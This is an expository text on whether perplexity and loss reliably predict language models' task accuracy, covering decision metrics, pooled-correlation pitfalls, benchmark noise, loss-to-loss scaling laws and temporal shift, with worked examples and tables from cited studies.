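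Viola recommends the mean maximum rank violation, a measure from robotics that gives a much tighter bound on regret. For each model, it takes the largest accuracy gap to any other model that the proxy wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these gaps across models. In the example, the gaps are 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1 points, so the average is 1.2. When the proxy ranks a single model first, the regret cannot exceed half the number of models times this average, which is 3 points here.

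Extrapolation error applies when the proxy yields a predicted score instead of a ranking. A team fits a curve to small models, uses it to predict the score of a large one, trains the large one and computes

extrapolation error = |predicted − measured| / measured

A prediction of 52 per cent for a model that scores 50 per cent has a relative error of 4 per cent. That is twice the relative difference between two corpora whose large models would score 50 and 51 per cent. But a curve that overestimates every candidate by 4 per cent still leads to the right choice, so relative error can't replace the ranking measures.

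Small errors in a fit can also become large when it is extrapolated. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the same scaling law several times, each time to a different sample of runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near those sizes but diverged far beyond them, because they gave very different estimates of the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. They also compared two positions for the normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal values in a stable range. When each design was fitted with its own irreducible error, the older design appeared to overtake the newer one at untested sizes, but when the two shared one value, the newer design stayed ahead.

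### Pooling different models, or different tasks

Suppose three large models have perplexity ranks 1, 2 and 3 and accuracy ranks 3, 2 and 1, while three small models have perplexity ranks 4, 5 and 6 and accuracy ranks 6, 5 and 4. Within each size, the perplexity order is the exact reverse of the accuracy order. Over all six models, though, the squared rank differences add up to 16, so Spearman's rho is 1 − 96/210, or +0.54.

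The positive value comes entirely from the nine pairs that combine a large model with a small one, which perplexity orders correctly. It gets the other six pairs wrong, so its decision accuracy is 9 out of 15, or 60 per cent. Someone who knew only the models' sizes, and guessed between models of equal size, would get 12 out of 15 right on average. Perplexity therefore does worse than size alone here, and a developer choosing between two models of the same size would do better to pick the one with higher perplexity.

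Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, note that perplexity tracks performance well in studies where model size varies. They trained 50 variants of a model, all with 1 billion parameters, and used perplexity to predict which variant in each pair would do better after fine-tuning. The predictions were right for 33 to 38 per cent of the 1,225 pairs, depending on the type of task.

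Pooling results across models can also hide a real relationship. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether the similarity of a model's internal representations of two African languages predicts how well a model trained to recognise names in one language will do so in the other. Over 396 combinations of model and language pair, rho was −0.18, but within each of the three models it was positive, at 0.37, 0.51 and 0.60. The model with the highest average similarity had the worst average performance, which was enough to reverse the pooled result, an example of Simpson's paradox.

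Pooling the scores of every model on every task into one correlation causes the same problem. Some tasks are much harder than others, so a proxy that reflected only task difficulty would have a high r without distinguishing between models. Viola gives an example from the *DataDecide* results, which cover 25 corpora and ten tasks. The scores of models with 530 million parameters correlate with those of models with 1 billion at 0.977. In the worst case, a proxy with that correlation could still lead a developer to the worst corpus on every task. In practice, correlation was a much better guide. Across 13 smaller training configurations, those with higher correlations tended to cause less regret, with a Kendall's tau of 0.79.

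### A narrow range of losses

The strength of a correlation depends on how much the models differ in loss. Suppose accuracy falls by 20 points for every nat of loss and also varies at random with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the models' losses have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, loss accounts for a standard deviation of 6 points in accuracy, and R² is 36/37, or 0.97. If the losses have a standard deviation of only 0.03 nats, loss accounts for 0.6 points, and R² is 0.36/1.36, or 0.26. The relationship between loss and accuracy is the same in both cases. Clarkson and Robinson's speech-recognition models, which varied widely in strength, are an example of the first case.

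In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data in the same order, varying only details of the architecture. They then continued training each model on longer inputs and tested it on long documents. The models had scored almost the same on ordinary benchmarks, but their long-document scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The R² between those scores and perplexity on held-out text, measured before the extra training, ranged from 0.01 to 0.39 across 11 text samples. It was highest for Wikipedia text and at most 0.20 for academic papers and code.

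A noisy test cannot be the whole explanation for such low values, because another predictor did much better. Bertsch and colleagues counted how many of four design choices each model had, such as processing only nearby text in some layers. That count alone had an R² of 0.67. The leave-one-out R², calculated by predicting each model's score from a line fitted to the other models, was still 0.61. The differences between the models were therefore real and largely predictable, but perplexity on ordinary text barely reflected them.

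Leave-one-out scores matter more when researchers have tried many proxies or tuned one, as Ito and colleagues did in speech recognition, because a proxy chosen or tuned on one set of data will look better on that data than on new data.

### Checkpoints counted as independent models

One training run can produce dozens of checkpoints, so it is an easy way to get many data points. However, each checkpoint is the previous one with a little more training. Loss usually falls during a run and most abilities improve, so loss will correlate with almost anything that rises over time.

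Udny Yule described the general problem in 1926 and called it "nonsense correlation". It affects random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Two independent random walks are often strongly correlated, so *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) warns that their correlation cannot be used to test whether they are independent. Using ranks does not solve the problem, and *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) examines how rank-based tests behave on such series.

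In *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a measure based on individual training examples grows along with the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on held-out data. They computed the correlation separately within each of 90 fine-tuning runs and treated each run, rather than each checkpoint, as one observation. The correlation was positive in all 90 runs. Because two quantities can correlate merely by rising steadily together, they then removed the linear trend over time, and the correlation was still positive in 89 runs.

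The correlation between loss and performance can have the opposite sign across checkpoints from the one it has across model sizes. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models on molecules written as strings of characters and tested how well they predicted chemical properties on 36 tasks. Across seven model sizes, lower loss usually went with better predictions. Across 17 checkpoints of a single run, lower loss went with worse predictions on 26 of the 36 tasks when the researchers froze the model and trained only a linear layer on top. Anyone who quotes a correlation between loss and performance therefore has to say what varied between the models.

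### Noise in the benchmark

A proxy can't predict the random part of a benchmark score. Heineman and colleagues found that the score of a model with 1 billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, varied by 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints of training. If two corpora produce models whose true accuracies differ by half a point, the less accurate model may score higher at the final checkpoint.

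The researchers defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst of a group of models, and its noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints. They divided both by the average score. Across benchmarks, neither measure alone correlated much with decision accuracy, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.791 with it. Averaging each model's last few checkpoints reduced the noise. When the researchers used models with 60 million parameters to rank corpora for models with 1 billion, this averaging raised decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks from 68.9 to 71.3 per cent.

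Noise also limits extrapolation. Heineman and colleagues used much smaller models to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters. The errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the large model's score fluctuated more between checkpoints (a correlation of 0.653 across benchmarks). An error smaller than that fluctuation is partly luck, because the measured score would have been different a few checkpoints earlier.

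Random error in benchmark scores limits how strongly a proxy can correlate with them. Suppose each score is a model's true ability plus a random error, and that two measurements of the same models have independent errors. If the two sets of scores correlate at c, ability accounts for a share c of the variance in each set, and a proxy that measured ability perfectly would correlate with either set at √c. So if repeated measurements correlate at 0.5, a perfect proxy would reach only about 0.71 on average. A higher correlation would have to come from chance or from a proxy that shares the benchmark's errors.

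### Paloma's correlation table

Paloma measures perplexity separately on many kinds of text, so it can be used to test which kind best predicts performance on a given task. Magnusson and colleagues tried this with six models they had trained on different corpora. They computed Spearman's rho between the models' rankings on each of 16 sources and each of eight tasks, which gives 128 correlations. Some of these follow.

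| Text source | ARC Challenge (science questions) | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | Winogrande (resolving pronouns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.38 | 0.60 | −0.77 | −0.03 |
| RedPajama | −0.52 | −0.20 | 0.94 | −0.46 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | −0.55 | 0.94 | −0.14 | −0.26 |
| 49 Wikipedia subject categories | −0.78 | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.67 |
| Dolma | −0.38 | 0.31 | 0.54 | −0.20 |

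None of the 16 sources tracks every task, since each has both positive and negative entries. The whole table has 71 negative entries and 57 positive ones.

The individual figures look large, but with only six models, rho must reach 0.886 or −0.886 to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. Of the 720 possible orders of six models, 12 give a rho of at least 0.886 with a given order, and another 12 give −0.886 or lower. Unrelated rankings would therefore pass the threshold about 3.3 per cent of the time, or roughly four times in 128 entries. In the table, only RedPajama with HellaSwag and Falcon RefinedWeb with BoolQ pass it, both at +0.94. That is fewer than chance alone would be expected to produce.

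The 128 entries are not independent evidence either. The rows for Dolma, 4chan and the manosphere forums are identical, so the six models must have ranked in the same order on all three, although the texts have little in common.

The table's caption does not state how to read the sign of a correlation. A positive entry means that lower perplexity goes with higher accuracy if both rankings put the best model first, but a negative entry means this if both run from the smallest number to the largest. Magnusson and colleagues give two examples of relationships between a source and a task, Wikipedia text with ARC Challenge (−0.78) and C4 with HellaSwag (−0.77), which suggests that the rankings run from smallest to largest. If so, the two strongest entries are evidence against perplexity as a predictor, since the models that predicted RedPajama text best did worst on HellaSwag. This is plausible,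 because RedPajama contains the arXiv papers on which the C4 model failed completely, and failing on LaTeX need not make a model worse at choosing how an everyday passage continues.

Magnusson and colleagues caution against reading much into the table because the six models' ranking on a task was unstable between checkpoints. Rankings from one checkpoint and the next correlated at only 0.513 on average. By the calculation above, a perfect proxy for the models' ability would correlate at about 0.72 with such results, well short of the 0.886 threshold. This estimate is rough, because the calculation is for Pearson's r and some of the change between checkpoints may be real. Neighbouring checkpoints also share most of their training, so their errors are probably not independent, and the true ceiling may be lower. An experiment with six models this similar was therefore unlikely to show that perplexity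 predicts task performance, even if it does.

### What a convincing test reports

A test of a proxy should use the kind of models the developer will choose between. If the choice is between corpora at a fixed model size, the test should use several models of that size trained on different corpora. It should report results separately for each model size, task and training run.

The report should include the score of a trivial alternative, such as ranking the models by size or training time. Viola recalls that John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts were 96.6 per cent correct, but that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2 per cent correct.

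The sample size is the number of separately trained models. Zeng and colleagues' 1,225 pairs come from 50 models, each of which appears in 49 pairs, so an error bar that treated the pairs as independent would be far too small. Resampling the models gives a more realistic one. Readers also need to know how many proxies the researchers tried and whether the best one still worked on models that weren't used to choose it.

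The highest correlation an experiment could have produced depends on the spread of the losses, the spread of the task scores and the agreement between repeated measurements of the task. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether a low correlation means that the proxy is poor, that the models were nearly identical or that the benchmark was too noisy to rank them.

Viola asks researchers to publish the full table of proxy scores and real results for every candidate and task, along with the regret of the decision the proxy is meant to support. If they report a correlation, they should say whether they pooled the tasks, and they should not report it alone. With the full table, readers can compute the measure that suits their own decision and check the signs of the correlations.

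## From loss on one kind of text to loss on another

How the candidate models differ largely determines whether the one that predicts web pages best will also predict medical text or computer code best. Researchers had already found a similar pattern in image classification, where it is easier to see.

### Accuracy on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on held-out images from the training collection and on images from a different source. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods, which label an image by its closest matches in the training data, to large neural networks. When the researchers plotted the two accuracies against each other, on axes that stretch the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a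 standard set of small photographs, and tested on a remake of it, and 0.984 for models tested on satellite images taken in later years than the training images.

The models lost a predictable amount of accuracy on the new images. Changing a model's size, its training time or the share of the training images used (from 1 to 80 per cent) changed its accuracy, but the same line still related accuracy on familiar images to accuracy on new ones. A developer choosing among such models could rank them on familiar images and expect the ranking to hold on the new ones.

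The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data sometimes broke down. On tissue slides that might contain cancer, models that were 95 per cent accurate at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent at a new hospital. On wildlife-camera photographs, models first trained on a large general collection followed a different line from models trained on the wildlife photographs alone. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the correlation can even turn negative when the training data are noisy and the images contain many irrelevant features.

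### The shifted power law

Language models show a similar regularity in their losses, except that the line is usually curved. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models, 88 on each of six corpora. One corpus was entirely code, one was mainly mathematics, and the others were mostly web text or mixtures. For all the models trained on one corpus, a single formula relates the loss on a text y to the loss on a text x:

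L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are one model's losses on the two texts. E_x is the floor, or irreducible loss, on text x, so L_x − E_x is the part that more training can still remove. E_y is the floor on text y for models trained on this corpus, so it can be far above the loss that training on y itself would reach. K sets how much of an improvement on x carries over to y, and the exponent κ (kappa) sets how that share changes as the model improves.

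Suppose K = 1 and the loss on x falls in two equal steps, from 1.0 nats above its floor to 0.6 and then to 0.2. If κ is 1.5, the loss on y falls by 0.54 nats in the first step and 0.38 in the second, so returns diminish. If κ is 0.5, it falls by 0.23 and then 0.33, so returns increase. Many of the curves relating loss on one corpus to loss on another were close to straight, with κ near 1. The clearest exceptions were the curves from corpora with little code to pure code, where returns diminished because a model can become very good at English without becoming much better at code. For multiple-choice tasks, κ was usually below 1.

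Fitting the curve takes two stages. The researchers first fit a scaling law to each loss separately, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants:

L = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β

This gives the two floors, and a second fit gives K and κ. Raising the part after E to the power κ and multiplying it by K gives an expression of the same form, with κβ in place of β, so the two formulas are compatible, but only if model size and training data trade off in the same way on both texts. If doubling the parameters helped as much as doubling the tokens on x but less on y, two models with equal loss on x would have different losses on y, and no single curve could fit them.

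To test extrapolation, the researchers trained six larger models, one per corpus, each with 3.3 billion parameters and about 20 times the compute of the largest model used in the fits. The curves still predicted well at that scale. In one test, they predicted the task loss of a large model trained on a new corpus, using results from eight small models trained on that corpus and a large model trained on another. Their two methods had errors of 1.2 and 1.6 per cent on HellaSwag, a passage-continuation task, compared with 9.2 per cent when assuming that both corpora would give the same loss. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the two methods had much larger errors of 10.2 and 17.6 per cent, compared with 24.8 per cent under the same assumption.

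The curves also reduce the number of training runs needed. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a similar formula linking the losses of two models of equal size and training length, each measured on the corpus it was trained on. With 88 models trained on one corpus and only eight on a second, they could translate the first corpus's scaling law into one for the second. Across the six corpora, the translated laws had R² values of 0.986 to 0.991, almost as good as laws fitted to all 88 models on the second corpus. Laws fitted to the eight models alone had values of 0.450 to 0.975.

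The method's weak point is estimating the irreducible loss, E, which is the floor for a model's loss. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that poor estimates of E caused most of their failed fits, and Lourie and colleagues got widely different values of E from repeated fits. An error in E matters little when a model's loss is far above the floor but a great deal when it is close, so the largest models are most likely to deviate from the fitted curve.

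### What moves the curve

All of the models in that study shared one design and one training recipe. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked which choices shift the curve, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They varied six factors, holding the others fixed where they could:

- the corpus: FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational content), C4, or a version of The Pile without copyrighted text
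- the tokenizer: a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries or one of about 50,000
- the architecture: mainly Llama, a transformer that can look back at every earlier token in its input, or Mamba, a state-space model that carries forward a running summary instead
- the size: from 59 million to 420 million parameters
- the context length: 1,024, 2,048 or 3,076 tokens
- the optimizer settings, such as the size of each training step and how it changes during the run

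They added public models with up to 20 billion parameters to the comparison. For each configuration they fitted a power law to between 200 and 800 checkpoints, then measured the area between the fitted curves over a range of 0 to 2 bits per byte. The area between the new curve and the baseline was 0.22 when they changed the corpus and 0.01 or 0.02 when they changed any other factor. Divided by the width of the range, these areas give an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte for the corpus and 0.01 or less for each of the other factors.

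Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers can choose architectures and settings for training efficiency and should focus on the data. This matches the image results, where changing the model moved it along the line, while changing the training data could shift the line.

An invented example shows what a shift in the curve means for someone choosing a corpus. Corpus A contains only web pages, and corpus B also contains court documents. On encyclopedia articles, models trained on either have a floor of 2.0 nats. A developer trains one model on each, and both reach a loss of 2.5 nats on encyclopedia articles, a perplexity of 12.2. Suppose that κ is 1 for both corpora, and that their curves from encyclopedia articles to legal contracts have these values:

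| Corpus | K | Floor on contracts | Loss on contracts | Perplexity on contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 × 0.5 + 2.2 = 2.8 | 16.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.0 | 7.4 |

This difference does not show up in the loss on encyclopedia articles. If the developer trains the model on corpus A for longer, until its loss on encyclopedia articles is 2.2, it will look clearly better than the other model. But its loss on contracts will have fallen only to 2.44. No amount of training on corpus A would bring the loss on contracts below 2.2, and the other model has already reached 2.0 with less training on corpus B.

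Real corpora behave in the same way. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report the losses of three Mamba models with 421 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens of a different corpus:

| Training corpus | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on C4 | Loss on The Pile | Average task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.66 | 4.02 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 3.70 | 2.75 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 3.31 | 3.17 | 4.13 | 4.75 |

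The models trained on The Pile and C4 have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text, but their losses differ by 1.38 nats on text from The Pile. Each model has the lowest loss on its own corpus, so a developer who compares them on held-out text from one of those corpora largely determines which model will look best. Averaging loss over several kinds of text can also favor a model that does worse on tasks. Over five text collections, the model trained on The Pile had the lowest average loss (3.41, against 3.63 for FineWeb-Edu and 3.61 for C4), but the FineWeb-Edu model had by far the lowest task loss. More than half of its advantage over the Pile model came from MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects.

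The last column gives the model's loss on the correct answer, given the question. The researchers did not check whether the model preferred that answer to the wrong ones, so the column does not measure accuracy. One Mamba model never did better than guessing on ARC Challenge, yet its task loss there followed the power law as closely as on other tasks. The close fit therefore doesn't show whether text loss predicts how many questions a model gets right.

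Changes other than the corpus had small effects on the curve, but some were consistent. Mamba and Llama models of similar size, trained on the same corpus, had losses on that corpus within 0.02 nats of each other in all six pairs. But in all four pairs where neither model had trained on The Pile, the Llama model had a lower loss on The Pile, by 0.08 to 0.17 nats. This difference is small compared with the gap between corpora, but it could matter to a developer choosing between the two architectures. Another group's FineWeb models also deviated noticeably from the expected curves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the cause is weight tying, which means using the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them, but they did not test this.

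The ranking of corpora can also change with scale, because each corpus has its own scaling-law slope and loss floor. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) therefore compares corpora quickly at a single scale, then fits scaling laws to check that the ranking holds at others.

### Mixture-of-experts models in and out of domain

The clearest evidence that architecture can matter comes from an older study of a design that Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not include. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have far more parameters than an ordinary (dense) model with little more computation per token. In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) trained both kinds on the same six English datasets, which were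 mostly web pages, news, stories and encyclopedia articles. The experts came in groups of 512, and each token used two from each group.

The researchers measured perplexity on held-out text from the training mixture (in-domain) and on the 22 parts of The Pile (out-of-domain). At similar training compute, the mixture-of-experts models had lower perplexity than the dense ones on all of these texts. In domain, a dense model needed 8 to 16 times as much compute to match a mixture-of-experts model, but on The Pile it needed only 2 to 4 times as much.

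Comparing models with about the same in-domain perplexity makes the difference clearer:

| Model | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | In-domain perplexity | Average perplexity on The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1.3 billion parameters | 3.57 | 12.48 | 12.36 |
| Mixture of experts, 15 billion | 0.43 | 12.58 | 13.97 |
| Dense, 13 billion | 32.67 | 8.97 | 9.39 |
| Mixture of experts, 207 billion | 4.53 | 8.76 | 10.28 |

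The model with 207 billion parameters was 2 per cent better in domain than the dense model with 13 billion, but 9 per cent worse on The Pile, and it was worse on all 22 of The Pile's parts. The gap was smallest on Wikipedia (8.60 against 8.56), which the training data included. It was about 9 per cent on GitHub code (4.41 against 4.03) and about 13 per cent on arXiv papers (7.72 against 6.86). If the power law's curve depended only on the corpus, the two models would have scored about the same on every text.

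The two studies need not conflict. Within each family, models with lower in-domain perplexity also had lower perplexity on The Pile. But the two families followed different curves, and at the same in-domain perplexity, mixture-of-experts models had higher perplexity on The Pile. The Llama and Mamba curves happen to nearly coincide. Artetxe and colleagues did not identify why their two families differed. They trained on 300 billion tokens from a corpus of 112 billion, so the models saw most passages more than twice, and this repetition may have contributed. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* later found that mixture-of-experts models overfit to repeated data more than dense ones do.

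That later study is also evidence against a large effect of domain. Its models had up to 1 billion parameters active for each token and were trained on a different mixture of data. Their losses on a wide range of held-out domains largely followed the same trends as their main validation loss. The trends could broadly agree and still leave a gap of 9 per cent, so the safest reading is that in-domain loss will usually identify the better design for a given amount of compute but may exaggerate its advantage on unfamiliar text.

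### Text newer than the training data

Every deployed model faces domain shift over time, because people use it on text written after its training data ends. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect by training pairs of 287-million-parameter models. One model in each pair trained only on documents from before the end of September 2017, and the other trained on an equal amount of data that included documents from 2018 and 2019. The researchers then tested both on the same held-out documents from those two years. The second model serves as a control, because some months' documents are harder to predict than others.

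| Test text | Model with recent data | Model without recent data | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (public WMT collection) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News (larger custom collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The gap between the outdated model and the one trained on recent data widened as the test documents moved further from the end of the outdated model's training period. Giving the outdated model 60 per cent more parameters lowered its perplexity by 5.5 per cent overall, but the gap grew just as quickly, and by late 2019 the smaller model with recent data had the lower perplexity.

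Average perplexity understates how poorly an outdated model predicts new or newly common words. Lazaridou and colleagues picked out 287 words that had become much more common or had appeared for the first time, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The outdated model's perplexity was 110 on these words, against 22 on all words. It was 695 on a word's first appearance in a document but 76 on its second if the first was still in the model's context, because the model could copy the word. Continuing to train the model on the test documents as they arrived reduced perplexity on the 287 words by 40 per cent, but overall perplexity by only about 1 per cent.

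They also tested whether the loss of fit hurt performance on tasks, and found that it depended on the task. They trained models on news up to successive years from 2012 to 2019 and asked them 438 questions about who held government posts in 2019. Accuracy fell substantially as the training data got older. On a reading-comprehension test, where the model answered questions about a news article it could see, models trained up to the end of 2008 and the end of 2009 both had an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 0.47 on questions from 2009. The comparison is uneven, because the reading test covered a gap of one year and the questions about officials covered gaps of up to seven. Still, the result is what one would expect if the main effect of old training data is that a model lacks newer facts, since a model that can see the article needs to remember few of them.

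Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, *TiC-LM*. They divided Common Crawl into 114 monthly releases from May 2013 to July 2024, trained models with 3 billion parameters on the first month, and updated them on each later month in turn. They scored every updated model on past, current and future months, and report its loss relative to a reference model trained on all the months together. The methods differed mainly in how they updated the model and how much older text they mixed back in (replay).

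Replay changed the loss in opposite directions on different kinds of text. The table gives the loss relative to the reference model on text from the period each model had just reached, so lower is better:

| Test text | New text only | Equal share of every month so far |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation (a machine-learning library) | −0.002 | 0.119 |
| Stack Overflow answers (programming) | 0.045 | 0.087 |
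| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.025 |
| NumPy documentation (an older numerical library) | 0.070 | 0.038 |

Replay helped on mathematics and NumPy, where the older releases contained more of the relevant text, and hurt on the faster-changing programming topics. A loss averaged over the whole web would hide this trade-off, and the method with the lowest average loss could be the wrong one for either kind of topic.

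Li and colleagues also measured average accuracy on 22 tasks, so loss on later text can be compared with task performance. Among the ten updating methods trained with the larger budget of 440 billion tokens, those with lower loss on future months tended to have higher accuracy (Spearman's rho = 0.48 between the two rankings). Those with lower loss on past months, a sign of better retention of old text, tended to have slightly lower accuracy (rho = −0.41). Neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, which for ten methods requires a rho of about 0.65 in either direction.

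The experiment could not have shown much more about the link between loss and accuracy. The ten accuracies lie between 48.8 and 50.1 per cent, and repeated runs of one method had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The losses are averaged over all the updated models, but the accuracies are for the last one only, and the tasks test general abilities that do not depend on the date. Li and colleagues also built fill-in-the-blank questions from dated Wikipedia facts, which would have tested the link more directly, but their models answered too few correctly to distinguish any trend over time from noise.

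## From loss on text to accuracy on tasks

Lower loss on medical text helps a developer only if it leads to more correct answers to medical questions. The link is exact when the text is the answer itself, because the loss then determines the probability the model assigns to that answer. If a model's perplexity on a three-token answer, given the question, is 3, the probability of the whole answer is 1/27, or 3.7 per cent. At a perplexity of 2, it is 1/8, or 12.5 per cent.

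Developers usually know the loss on running text instead. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, give two reasons why this loss might not predict accuracy. The first is that it averages over documents of very uneven difficulty. The second is that when the training data contain nothing like the question, the probability of the right answer depends on how the model generalises, which may vary with its size as well as its loss. Even so, several large experiments have found a close relationship between loss and accuracy.

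### Average error as a function of loss

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three corpora: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They measured each model's loss L on held-out C4 text and its error rate, the share of questions it got wrong, averaged over a set of tests. For models trained on the same corpus, the points followed a curve:

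Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate that a very weak model approaches, and k and γ are constants fitted to the data. Since e^(−L) is 1 divided by the perplexity, the law can also be written as Err = ε − k × perplexity^(−γ). When ε = 1, k = 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer, it reduces to the calculation for the three-token answer above. Fitting the constants lets the same formula describe an average over tests with different answer lengths and guessing rates.

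Under this law, each equal cut in loss lowers the error rate by more than the one before. If ε is 0.75, k is 3 and γ is 1, lowering the loss from 3.0 to 2.7 nats reduces the error rate by 5.2 percentage points, from 60.1 to 54.8 per cent. Lowering the loss again to 2.4 nats reduces the error rate by 7.1 points, to 47.8 per cent. The reductions keep growing until the loss reaches its lowest possible value.

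To predict the error rate of a model that nobody has trained yet, Gadre and colleagues use three steps:

1. Train small models and fit a formula that gives loss from the training computation and the number of training tokens per parameter.
2. Fit the error law to the losses and error rates of the small models.
3. Put the large model's planned computation and tokens into the first formula, and put the resulting loss into the error law.

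The formula in step 1 comes from a standard scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^α, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. If M is the number of tokens per parameter, D/N, then N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6). Substituting these, and writing η for α/2, gives

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

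where a and b absorb the other constants. At a fixed amount of computation, the term with a grows when a small model trains for very long, and the term with b grows when a large model trains too briefly. The formula therefore covers "over-trained" models, which developers train far beyond the most efficient point because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

Gadre and colleagues very accurately predicted the average error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from models that took one twentieth of the computation to train. Their method was much less accurate for individual tests. The table gives the relative errors of the predictions for this model. The predictions in each row come from a fit to models trained on one corpus.

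| Training corpus | Average of 17 tests | ARC-Easy (school science) | LAMBADA (final word of a passage) | OpenBookQA (science facts) | HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 28.96% | 15.01% | 16.80% | 79.58% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.21% | 14.39% | 8.44% | 25.73% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.06% | 16.55% | 1.92% | 81.96% |

If a model gets 40 per cent of questions wrong, a prediction of its error rate that is off by 80 per cent in relative terms would be either 8 or 72 per cent, which is too inaccurate to use for planning.

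The figure of 0.05 per cent was also partly luck. The error law has three constants, and the researchers fitted it to only six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. When they left that one out, the relative error rose from 0.05 to 10.64 per cent. Predicting accuracy therefore needs larger pilot models and more computing time than predicting loss, about 1,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor compared with about 100.

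Gadre and colleagues selected the 17 tests from 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance, to ensure they measured signal rather than noise. They report that adding tests on which their models were still guessing, such as MMLU, did not invalidate the result. But because of this selection, the best evidence concerns abilities that small models had already begun to acquire.

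### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of their 12 tests, including HellaSwag and the trivia questions of TriviaQA, scores improved from the start as the training loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese. Scores on these stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss had fallen to about 2.2 nats, and then climbed.

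When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the three model sizes fell on the same curves. A checkpoint of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and an earlier checkpoint of the 6-billion-parameter model with the same loss got the same score. Spearman's rho between loss and score was between −0.80 and −0.996 on every test. Correlations across checkpoints are weak evidence on their own, because loss and score may both improve as training continues, but a shared trend over time cannot explain the overlap between sizes. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their final scores also largely fell on common curves. All 28 scored close to chance on the four hard tests, so the evidence for the threshold comes from the three long runs.

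A threshold in loss explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly in large models. With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls as a power of model size:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

If a model can pass a test only when its loss is below η (a threshold here, not the exponent in Gadre's formula), it needs at least N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. With η = 2.2, L∞ = 1.7 and α = 0.25, that is 16 times N₀. A smaller model can cross the same threshold if it trains on more text, so size alone is a poor guide to whether a model can pass the test.

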